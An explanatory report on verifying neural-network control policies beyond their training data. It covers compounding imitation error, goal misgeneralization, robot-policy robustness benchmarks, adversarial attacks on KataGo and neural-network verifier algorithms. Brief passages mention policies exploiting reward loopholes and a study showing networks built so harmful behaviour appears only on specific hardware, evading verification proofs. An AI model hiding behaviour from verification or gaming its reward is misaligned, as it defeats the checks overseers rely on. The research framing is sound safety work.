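# Verifying learned control policies outside their training data

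## What does it mean to verify a controller outside its training data?

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what its motors, valves or brakes do next. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as formulas whose behaviour they could analyse. A learned control policy instead uses a neural network to turn the machine's state, or readings from its sensors, into an action. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, dates the first attempts at this to the 1960s and credits the present revival to faster hardware, better software and deeper networks that can work from camera images.

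Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state is the list of numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures) from which, given the next action, one can predict what happens next, and a dynamics model f is an equation that makes the prediction. The policy, π, maps the state to an action. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write plant and policy together as

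x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

In a closed loop, each action changes the state, and the new state is the policy's next input. A network that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next, but, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses, a policy influences its own inputs. Small errors can therefore compound over a long run.

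Control policies are commonly trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm fits the network to a record of what an expert did. Neither method guarantees that the policy will behave as intended. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point to policies that exploit loopholes in the reward and policies that overfit their demonstrations. With both methods, the weights depend on a limited sample of states, dynamics and sensor readings, drawn from the training distribution. Conditions that are rare or absent under that distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Verifying a policy outside its training data means proving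 a property of the closed loop under such conditions.

### A plant with one number for its state

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, say the lean of a balancing machine away from upright. Without control the lean grows by a fifth at every step, and the actuator adds a push u:

next x = 1.2x + u

The actuator cannot push harder than 1 in either direction (|u| ≤ 1), and the machine is safe as long as |x| ≤ 6. The policy is a network with two hidden units. Each is a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

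u = −0.7 [ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1]

Suppose training covered only the states with |x| ≤ 1. In that range the first ReLU gives x + 1, the second gives 0, and the bracket comes to x, so u = −0.7x. Once x passes 1, the second unit switches on and the bracket becomes (x + 1) − (x − 1) − 1 = 1, so the push stays at −0.7 however far the machine leans. Below −1 both units are off, the bracket is −1 and the push is +0.7. The network therefore computes −0.7x, clipped at ±0.7. Larger networks can clip their output too, since Everett notes that two extra ReLUs at the output are enough to build in an actuator limit.

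Inside the training range the closed loop is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. The lean halves at every step, and no test in that range would show any trouble. Two starts outside it go differently:

| Step | Start at x = 3 | Start at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 4.22 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 4.54 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 5.65 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 6.08 |

If the machine starts at 3, it is back in its training range at the ninth step and then settles towards zero, but if it starts at 4, it leaves the safe region at the ninth step. The boundary between these outcomes is the state where the push exactly cancels the growth. Solving 1.2x − 0.7 = x puts it at x = 3.5, and by symmetry there is another at −3.5. As long as x is above 1, every step multiplies its distance from 3.5 by 1.2, so x falls if it starts below 3.5 and rises if it starts above.

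Both starts are out of distribution, but only one is dangerous. The threshold of 3.5 follows from the growth rate and the size of the push, so it could not have been found by measuring distance from the training data either.

### What there is to prove

A specification is a precise statement of what the closed loop must do or avoid. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts any violation of it as a failure. Most controller specifications belong to a few families. A safety specification rules out bad states at every step, for example by requiring that |x| ≤ 6. A stability specification requires the state to stay bounded near a target or, in the stronger form that matters here, to converge to it. A reach specification requires the state to get to a goal, often by a deadline and often with a safety condition attached.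 Everett defines the combined "reach-avoid" specification using sets of possible states. Every state possible at the last step must lie in the goal, and no state possible along the way may lie in a forbidden region. Engineers can state all of these unambiguously in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

Even in the small example, a machine can satisfy one family of specifications without satisfying the others. A machine that starts at exactly 3.5 stays there forever, so it satisfies the safety specification at every step but never converges or reaches the range |x| ≤ 1.

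### Testing, statistics and proof

The simplest way to check a specification is to run the closed-loop system and see whether it fails. Corso and colleagues list three goals for such testing: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. One failure proves that the system violates the specification, but passing tests don't prove that it satisfies it, since sampled runs can miss states the system can reach. An eight-step test from x = 4 ends at 5.65, inside the safe region, and counts as a pass.

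A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure. If an engineer draws 1,000 starting states at random and none of them fails, the probability of failure is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds only for starting states drawn in the same way. If all 1,000 came from |x| ≤ 1, the bound is correct for that sampling method but does not apply to x = 4. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that simulation-based checks scale better than formal methods to nonlinear systems, but that their conclusions depend heavily on which operating conditions the samples covered.

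A proof covers every case in a set, even an infinite one, and for the example it takes a few lines. If x lies between 1 and 3.5, the next state is 1.2x − 0.7, which is at least 0.5 and smaller than x. If x lies between 0 and 1, the next state is half of x. Negative states mirror positive ones. The lean therefore never grows from any start with |x| < 3.5, which proves safety. While |x| is above 1, its gap to 3.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so after finitely many steps the state enters the range where it halves at every step, which proves convergence.

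For a network of realistic size, a program called a verifier has to find the proof. The tool that Li and colleagues describe returns one of three answers: verified, falsified or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Only soundness is essential, although a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. A program that answered "verified" whenever a random search found no counterexample would only be testing the property, because the search could miss a counterexample.

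Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. If this set avoids the forbidden region, so does every possible outcome. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the property may still hold even if the set overlaps the region. In the example, starts between 1 and 3 lead to next states between 0.5 and 2.9. A crude verifier that used only the range of the push, −0.7 to 0.7, would bound the next states by 0.5 and 4.3, and could not confirm that they stay below 3.5.

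A verifier with a sound design may still contain bugs. These are hard to catch because, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out, when one tool claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, it is unclear whether the proof is valid. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of problems designed to expose such bugs. Every property in the set is false, some with counterexamples hidden from the usual search methods, so any claim of a proof probably reveals a bug. Even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, because proofs normally assume exact real-number arithmetic, while hardware rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that somebody who knows the deployment hardware can build a network whose harmful behaviour appears only on that hardware.

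Verifiers also differ in how much of the loop they examine. Single-step verification looks at one decision. In Marzari and colleagues' formulation, the user specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the property fails if any input in the first set leads to an output in the second. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the policy must not choose "forward" for any lidar reading within the sensor's noise. This requires no model of the plant, so ordinary neural network verifiers can handle such problems directly. Multi-step verification looks at whole runs. The user specifies a set of starting states, and the property fails if any run from that set ever enters an unsafe state. This requires a dynamics model, and the computation grows much harder with the length of the run. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*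 (2025) calls the two kinds open-loop and closed-loop verification. The balancing machine shows why single-step verification cannot replace multi-step verification. Its network satisfies the single-step property "whenever the machine leans by 1 or more, the policy pushes it back with a force of 0.7" at every such state, including x = 4, but the machine still falls from x = 4.

### Unfamiliar states, dynamics and observations

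Engineers use "out-of-distribution" loosely. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed definition, and often no explicit one. It helps to specify which part of the interaction between the policy and its environment changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five possibilities: the starting state, the dynamics, the observations, the reward, and the way hardware and software execute the policy. The reward no longer affects a policy once its weights are fixed, and execution is the rounding problem discussed above, which leaves starting states, dynamics and observations.

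An unfamiliar state is one the training data did not cover, although the plant and sensors are the same as in training. x = 3 and x = 4 are both examples. In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) studied this problem on a real robot that had learned manipulation tasks from demonstrations. An outside push, for instance, could move the robot away from the demonstrated states. The imitation policy alone then failed, but it completed the tasks when combined with a routine for returning to familiar states. A policy can also reach new states through its own actions. Wibowo and colleagues count that as a consequence of something else rather than a separate shift, which is a sensible distinction for diagnosis but makes no difference to a proof.

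When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly wear out, until a learned model of its flight becomes dangerously wrong. Suppose the balancing machine carries a heavier load and its lean grows by a factor of 1.25 per step instead of 1.2. The threshold drops from 3.5 to 0.7/0.25 = 2.8. A start at x = 3, which used to recover, now moves to 3.05 and keeps growing, although the network's output at x = 3 has not changed.

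With changed observations, the same state produces a different reading, as when a drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. If the balancing machine's lean sensor reads 0.5 too high, the closed loop near upright becomes 1.2x − 0.7(x + 0.5) = 0.5x − 0.35, and the machine settles at x = −0.7. It is in no danger of falling, so it still meets the safety specification, but it stays tilted and doesn't converge to zero.

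A controller's success under one kind of change is weak evidence that it will succeed under another. In the published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of training methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best for every component. None of the studies they selected for closer mapping tested a change in the observation mechanism.

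### What a proof covers and what can break it

The proof for |x| < 3.5 used the plant equation, the network's weights and a range of states, but not the training range |x| ≤ 1. Training determined the weights, but once they are fixed, a proof can cover x = 3 as readily as x = 0.3. Verification is attractive for unfamiliar states mainly because it can cover conditions that nobody sampled, which no amount of testing on held-out data can do. But it cannot cover a plant that behaves differently from the model. If the growth rate changes to 1.25, the proof is still valid for the original plant equation but no longer applies to the actual plant.

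A guarantee consists of a set of states, a model and a specification, and each can fail to match the deployment. The machine may start outside the set, at x = 4. Its dynamics or sensors may differ from the model. The specification may also be weaker than what people needed. For example, "From x = 4, the lean stays within 6 for eight steps" is true and easy to prove, even though the machine falls at the ninth step. Engineers try to prevent such mismatches by writing down the conditions in which a system may operate, called its operational design domain, but this does not ensure that the system will only meet those conditions.

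In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish abstract guarantees, which hold for a model, from operational guarantees, which hold for a real system in its surroundings. An abstract guarantee implies an operational one only if a list of assumptions is true. The researchers collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they gave to assumptions, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling and 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. Many safety and robustness claims held only from declared starting states, and explicit assumptions about the neural networks themselves were rare. The exact shares depend on which papers they chose and how they coded them, and some sensing assumptions may be implicit in larger models. The imbalance is still a concern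 for learned policies, because changed observations are among the most common differences between training and deployment, and nobody will check an unwritten assumption.

*Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large robot models, notes that safety conditions from control theory are only as reliable as the state estimate and model they depend on, and that observations unlike the training data can make both less reliable. Sinha and colleagues regard provable safety as virtually unattainable for autonomous systems without restrictive assumptions, because nobody can identify every feature of the environment that affects a learned component. That seems right for a household robot or a drone over a city. Their conclusion is less discouraging for a machine whose loads, speeds and sensor errors engineers can measure and bound, because the engineers can then test the restrictive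 assumptions.

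## Why do learned policies fail in unfamiliar states?

Somebody started the balancing machine outside its training range, but often a policy's own errors carry a machine into states that the training data did not cover.

### How small errors lead away from the data

A driving policy that imitates a careful human learns from recordings in which the car is almost always in the middle of its lane. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, a position the recordings rarely include, so the next error is likely to be larger.

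Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Suppose a run lasts H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a step spent off the road. Suppose also that, in the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability at most ε per step. Until its first mistake the policy follows the expert's path, so the error rate measured on the expert's data applies. After that it may be in a state that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t therefore has probability at most ε and costs at most H − t + 1. Adding up over all steps gives

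extra cost ≤ ε[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

which grows with the square of H. With one mistake per thousand decisions, the bound is about 5 bad steps in a run of 100 but about 500 in a run of 1,000.

The bound is quadratic in the horizon H because the demonstrations contain no recoveries from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") as a remedy. In each round, the current policy runs, the expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and the algorithm retrains the policy on all the data so far. After enough rounds, ε can describe the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. If one wrong action followed by expert control adds at most u to the cost, the total extra cost is at most about uεH, which is linear in H. But u is a small constant only if the expert can recover from any single mistake. If a mistake is irreversible,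 u can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again.

Robot developers still use versions of this loop. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a human supervisor takes over when the robot is about to go wrong, and the corrections become training data. One of them, HIL-SERL, reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. Constant supervision takes a lot of human time, so other systems try to predict when the robot needs help. The corrections still cover only the states the robot reached while somebody was supervising it.

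### Continuous actions

Both bounds are based on counting mistakes, which makes sense when the choice is between left and right. But a steering angle is a real number, and a learned policy will almost never match it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple case where n examples are enough to learn a function to within an error of about 1/n, yet its output still differs from the correct value with probability 1. If any difference counts as a mistake, then ε = 1 and the quadratic bound is useless.

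The effect of each error then depends on its size and on whether the closed loop shrinks or amplifies it. Inside its training range, the balancing machine halves its lean at every step, so if the push is always off by 0.05 in the same direction, the lean settles at 0.1. Above x = 1 the push is constant, and any difference between two runs grows by 20% per step. A machine that starts at 3.51 instead of 3.50 reaches 3.88 after twenty steps.

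Simchowitz and his co-authors proved that error can grow exponentially even in plants that are stable without control. They constructed a family of problems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast, both without any control and under the expert's control. For any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from demonstrations alone, there is a problem in the family where the error in deployment over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. At 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. If the uncontrolled plant may be unstable, the factor becomes 2^H, and no learning algorithm or type of policy avoids it. This second result requires a state with enough dimensions, so it doesn't apply to a plant whose state is a single number.

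The proof uses two plants that look identical in the demonstrations. Near the target, the state has two components, and the expert's data vary only in the second. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.4, a policy that matches the expert on the second component multiplies any deviation in the first by 1.4 + a in one plant and by a − 0.9 in the other, where a is the policy's response to the first component. These multipliers differ by 2.3, so whatever a is, at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. Deviations therefore grow by at least 15 per cent per step in one of the plants, and there is no way to tell from the data which plant the policy is controlling.

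This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways to avoid it. If the expert's runs spread widely enough around the usual path, ordinary imitation works and the error multiplier grows only in proportion to H. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth. Someone who knows the dynamics can also restrict the search to policies that stabilise the plant. A proof about the closed loop requires the same knowledge. Validation error was a poor guide to performance. For ordinary imitation on their hard problem, the error on held-out expert data fell during training while the policy performed worse when run.

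### What a network computes where it has no data

Compounding error explains how a policy reaches an unfamiliar state. Its actions there depend on how its network extrapolates beyond the training data, and the data barely constrain that extrapolation.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output changes linearly with the input. Far enough out in any direction, no more units switch on or off, so the output continues in a straight line. Training fits these linear pieces to the data, but a unit that switches on only beyond the data contributes nothing to any training example, so the usual training algorithms cannot use the data to adjust it. Its weights depend on their random starting values and on earlier training. Two networks with the same training error can therefore behave very differently away from the data, and engineers can use their disagreement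 as a warning sign.

For the balancing machine, three different small networks can all compute u = −0.7x exactly on the training range |x| ≤ 1. The first is the network from the previous section. The second is −0.7[ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)], whose push grows outside that range until it reaches the actuator's limit of 1. The third is −0.7[ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x − 1) − 1], whose push shrinks beyond x = 1 and then reverses.

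| Beyond x = 1, the push | Push at x = 3 | Recovers from positive leans below |
|---|---|---|
| stays constant | −0.7 | 3.5 |
| keeps growing, up to the limit | −1 | 5 |
| shrinks and reverses | +0.7 | 1.56 |

No test within the training range can distinguish these networks. From x = 3, two of them bring the machine back, while the one that reverses pushes it past 6 in two steps. A real robot's state has many more components, and its training data may hardly vary in some of them, so such networks can differ in many more directions.

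### Learning a different goal

A policy can also remain competent in an unfamiliar state but do the wrong thing. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem considerably.

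Something similar happens in vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such models on variations of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. They changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in view, and changed the success criterion to match. The robot still tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. With a blank instruction, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as with the original instructions on one group of tasks, though much worse on tasks with many steps. In training, the scene alone had often been enough to predict which object to pick up.

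This kind of failure is hard to catch through verification because an agent that runs past the coin without hitting anything satisfies every safety specification. To detect the error, somebody has to write a reach specification with the coin as its target and check it for coin positions that never occurred in training.

### How much robot policies lose when conditions change

LIBERO-Plus also measures how often ten models succeed under seven kinds of change, applied one at a time. Fei and colleagues moved the camera, altered the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, varied the lighting, changed the background, added image noise, and rearranged the objects. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for six of the models.

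| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
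| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Scores of 94 to 97 per cent under the original conditions are a poor guide to the other scores in the same row. A different starting pose is an unfamiliar state, and it lowers the score of every model in the table by at least 44 percentage points. Moving the camera changes the observations, and failures are less surprising when the move is large, up to twice the original distance. The layout tests suggest that models memorised positions, because several coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was somewhere new. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly attributes scores above 90 per cent largely to rote memorisation of the training set. Its protocol, as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes it,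 changes objects, positions, wording or the task itself, with 200 runs for each kind of change in each of four groups of tasks.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs per setting, and found that success was consistently lower than the separate effects would predict. A model that passes each test individually may therefore still fail when the light and the camera change together.

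*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, extends the tests to the robot's own sensors and to the dynamics. It covers seven models and 22 kinds of change at three levels of severity, with 93,800 runs in all. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of runs under normal conditions and in 40 to 63 per cent on average under the changes. Some of that drop may come from the test set-up, because TBD-VLA kept about 68 per cent of its normal success at every level of motion blur, even as the blur tripled in size. Losses that grow with severity are better evidence that the change itself causes failures. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 per cent of its normal success under mild blur, 28.6 per cent under medium and 2.2 per cent under strong. A delay between command and movement, which changes the dynamics, hurt all seven models more as it grew. At five steps of delay, they kept between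 16 and 45 per cent of their normal success.

The two benchmarks' results on language seem to conflict. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but Chen and colleagues found that adding a single irrelevant clause cut its success to 0.5 per cent of normal. They may have used different versions of the model, and they certainly changed the instructions in different ways. Both results could also be right, since a network can make little use of an input that looks normal and still fail when that input looks strange.

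### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game Go far better than any human, so its failures can't be put down to immature technology, as those of VLA models could be. Its "plant" is the rules of Go, which are exactly the same in training and in play, and it receives the board position without noise. If KataGo fails, the only unfamiliar thing is the state.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a threat that KataGo does not detect until too late. Letting KataGo search further ahead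 helped only partly, as the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the training data. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The strengthened program stopped losing to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games against the final defender when it examined fewer positions per move but still played at a superhuman level. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove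 the weakness. Most of the successful attacks used variants of the same ring, which humans find no harder to defend against than the original.

A later hybrid design, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), cut the success rate of the known ring attack from 70.4 to 23.9 per cent. This improvement was measured against an existing adversary. Some of the defences that Tseng and colleagues studied also held against existing adversaries, but none of them withstood newly trained ones.

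A proof has to cover every state in a set, including the ones that only an adversary would find. KataGo had played enormous numbers of games against itself without learning to handle a position that amateurs understand. The Go win rates don't measure how often a robot will fail, though, because wind and worn bearings don't search for its weak points.

### How far broader training helps

The most common response to these failures is to train on more varied data, which helps considerably. In domain randomisation, engineers randomly vary masses, friction, lighting or camera positions in the simulator so that training covers conditions that would otherwise be unfamiliar. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 runs in varied scenes. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Under camera changes, the rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent,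 but with unfamiliar starting poses it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

Better designs also help. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a model that expresses its movements relative to what it observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates, reached 66.0 per cent with unfamiliar starting poses, compared with 50.3 per cent for the best model Fei and colleagues had tested. It reached 69.7 per cent under camera changes and 98.3 per cent under lighting changes. Another method, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), made a model much less sensitive to visual changes but did not fix its weaknesses with instructions and starting poses. It is harder to tell whether size alone helps, because the models in these benchmarks also differ in architecture and training data. Learned policies can generalise,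 since a policy that handles 93 per cent of new camera positions has learned far more than a list of memorised movements.

But 93 per cent is an average over the camera positions that the researchers chose to test. About one run in fourteen still fails, and the average doesn't show which positions cause the failures. More varied training could also teach the balancing machine to push harder at larger leans. That could raise its threshold from 3.5 to almost 5, but no further, because at 5 even the strongest possible push only stops the lean from growing. The success rate over sampled starts would rise with the threshold, but it wouldn't show exactly where the threshold is.

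## What can be proved about the network on its own?

The query in single-step verification is whether a policy's output π(x) is acceptable for every input x in a set X.

X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. It can contain states absent from the training data, or every reading that a miscalibrated sensor might produce. The query cannot represent a change in the dynamics, because it does not include a model of them.

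For the balancing machine, let X be the leans from 0 to 2, half of which lie outside the training range. Suppose a push is acceptable if it doesn't point away from upright and is no stronger than 0.75, so u must lie between −0.75 and 0. This property holds for every x in X, since the push actually ranges from −0.7 to 0. The verifier must prove this without trying every x.

### Exact answers and why they are expensive

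Each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once the verifier fixes this choice for every unit, the network becomes a linear function. Finding its worst output over a box is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly, so an exact method can check the on/off patterns one by one. The example network has two units and therefore four patterns, but its first unit, ReLU(x + 1), is on for every lean between 0 and 2, which leaves two to check. When the second unit is off, x is at most 1 and u = −0.7x. When it is on, x is at least 1 and u = −0.7. The output is acceptable in both cases, which completes the proof.

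A network with 300 units has 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Most cannot occur for any input in the box, and good solvers discard large groups at a time, but the number left can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast.

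One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns these puzzles into ReLU networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. If s is the number of true terms in a clause, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. To stop inputs from taking values such as 0.5, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This expression is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum to be zero forces every input to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some set of inputs satisfies every clause and keeps the second output at zero. With v variables and c clauses,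 a single hidden layer of c + 2v units is enough. A verifier that was fast and exact on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly and exactly.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, some of which had as many as 100 variables.

### Intervals

The cheapest alternative to exact solving is to push ranges through the network layer by layer. For leans between 0 and 2, the first unit's output lies between 1 and 3. The second unit receives x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The bracket in the policy's formula is the first output minus the second minus 1, and its range is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 to 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. Multiplying by −0.7 gives

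−1.4 ≤ u ≤ 0.7

This interval is sound but much too wide. The value −1.4 would require the lean to be 2 at the first unit and 1 or less at the second. Interval arithmetic allows that combination because it tracks only the range of each unit, not the fact that both depend on the same x.

### Linear relaxation

A better method bounds each unit with straight lines in x instead of plain numbers. The first unit is always on and equals x + 1 exactly. Only the second is undecided. For a ReLU whose input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number h, the line through the two end points,

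h(z − l)/(h − l),

never lies below the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never lies above it. Here z = x − 1, l = −1 and h = 1, so the second unit's output lies between α(x − 1) and x/2.

The bracket equals x minus that output. The upper line makes it at least x/2, which is never negative, so u is never above 0. The lower line makes it at most x − α(x − 1), whose largest value on the box is 2 − α, at x = 2. Hence

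−0.7(2 − α) ≤ u ≤ 0

With α = 0 the lower limit is −1.4, no better than before. It rises to −1.05 with α = 0.5 and to the true value, −0.7, with α = 1, so one well-chosen line is enough to recover the exact range.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, automates this choice. It works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with lines until only the original inputs remain, which preserves the dependence on x that intervals lose. A pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The program then adjusts the α of each undecided unit to tighten the result. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound remains correct even if a poor choice leaves it loose. The looseness accumulates in deeper networks because each unit's lines depend on l and h, which the verifier usually has to estimate from earlier layers.

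### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to settle the query, the verifier splits the box and computes new bounds for each piece. In the example, suppose it had used α = 0 and obtained −1.4. It could then split the box at x = 1. The second unit is off below 1 and on above it, so the linear bounds become exact on both pieces and the proof is complete.

Plain intervals gain less from splitting. They are exact enough on [0, 1], but above 1 a piece of width w gives a lower limit of −0.7(1 + w), so the verifier must cut the range from 1 to 2 into 14 pieces to confirm that the push is never stronger than 0.75. That is manageable with one input, but if a state had six components and each needed 14 pieces, the verifier would have to check about 7.5 million boxes. This growth is the main reason tight bounds are worth the extra computation.

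It also matters where the verifier splits. The obvious rule is to cut the longest side of the box. α,β-CROWN can instead multiply the width of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the current linear bound and cut the side with the largest product, which avoids splitting a wide input that hardly affects the output. It can also split on a unit instead of the box, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. This suits image networks, whose thousands of inputs are far too many to cut one at a time.

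The program first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box. If the bounds are inconclusive, it starts branching and processes tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. Branching on every undecided ReLU would always settle the question given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, but with a time limit the program may return "unknown".

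### What the tools managed in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which together cover 94 per cent of the instances. It also came first in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a new verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 instances and gave no wrong answers.

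An entry called SuperSimple shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but the parameter count matters less than the architecture, the size of the input box and the number of undecided units. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, though some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. On a new set of image classifiers, selected partly because earlier runs had timed out, it solved 38 of 60.

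For control, the most relevant benchmarks are these. The counts of true and false properties come from α,β-CROWN's results.

| Benchmark | What the tools check | Instances | True | False | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice from aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Whether a taxiing aircraft's controller stays close to a set of linear models | 60 | 59 | 1 | 9 |
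| cersyve | Safety certificates for small control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | A Lyapunov condition for a simulated quadrotor | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |
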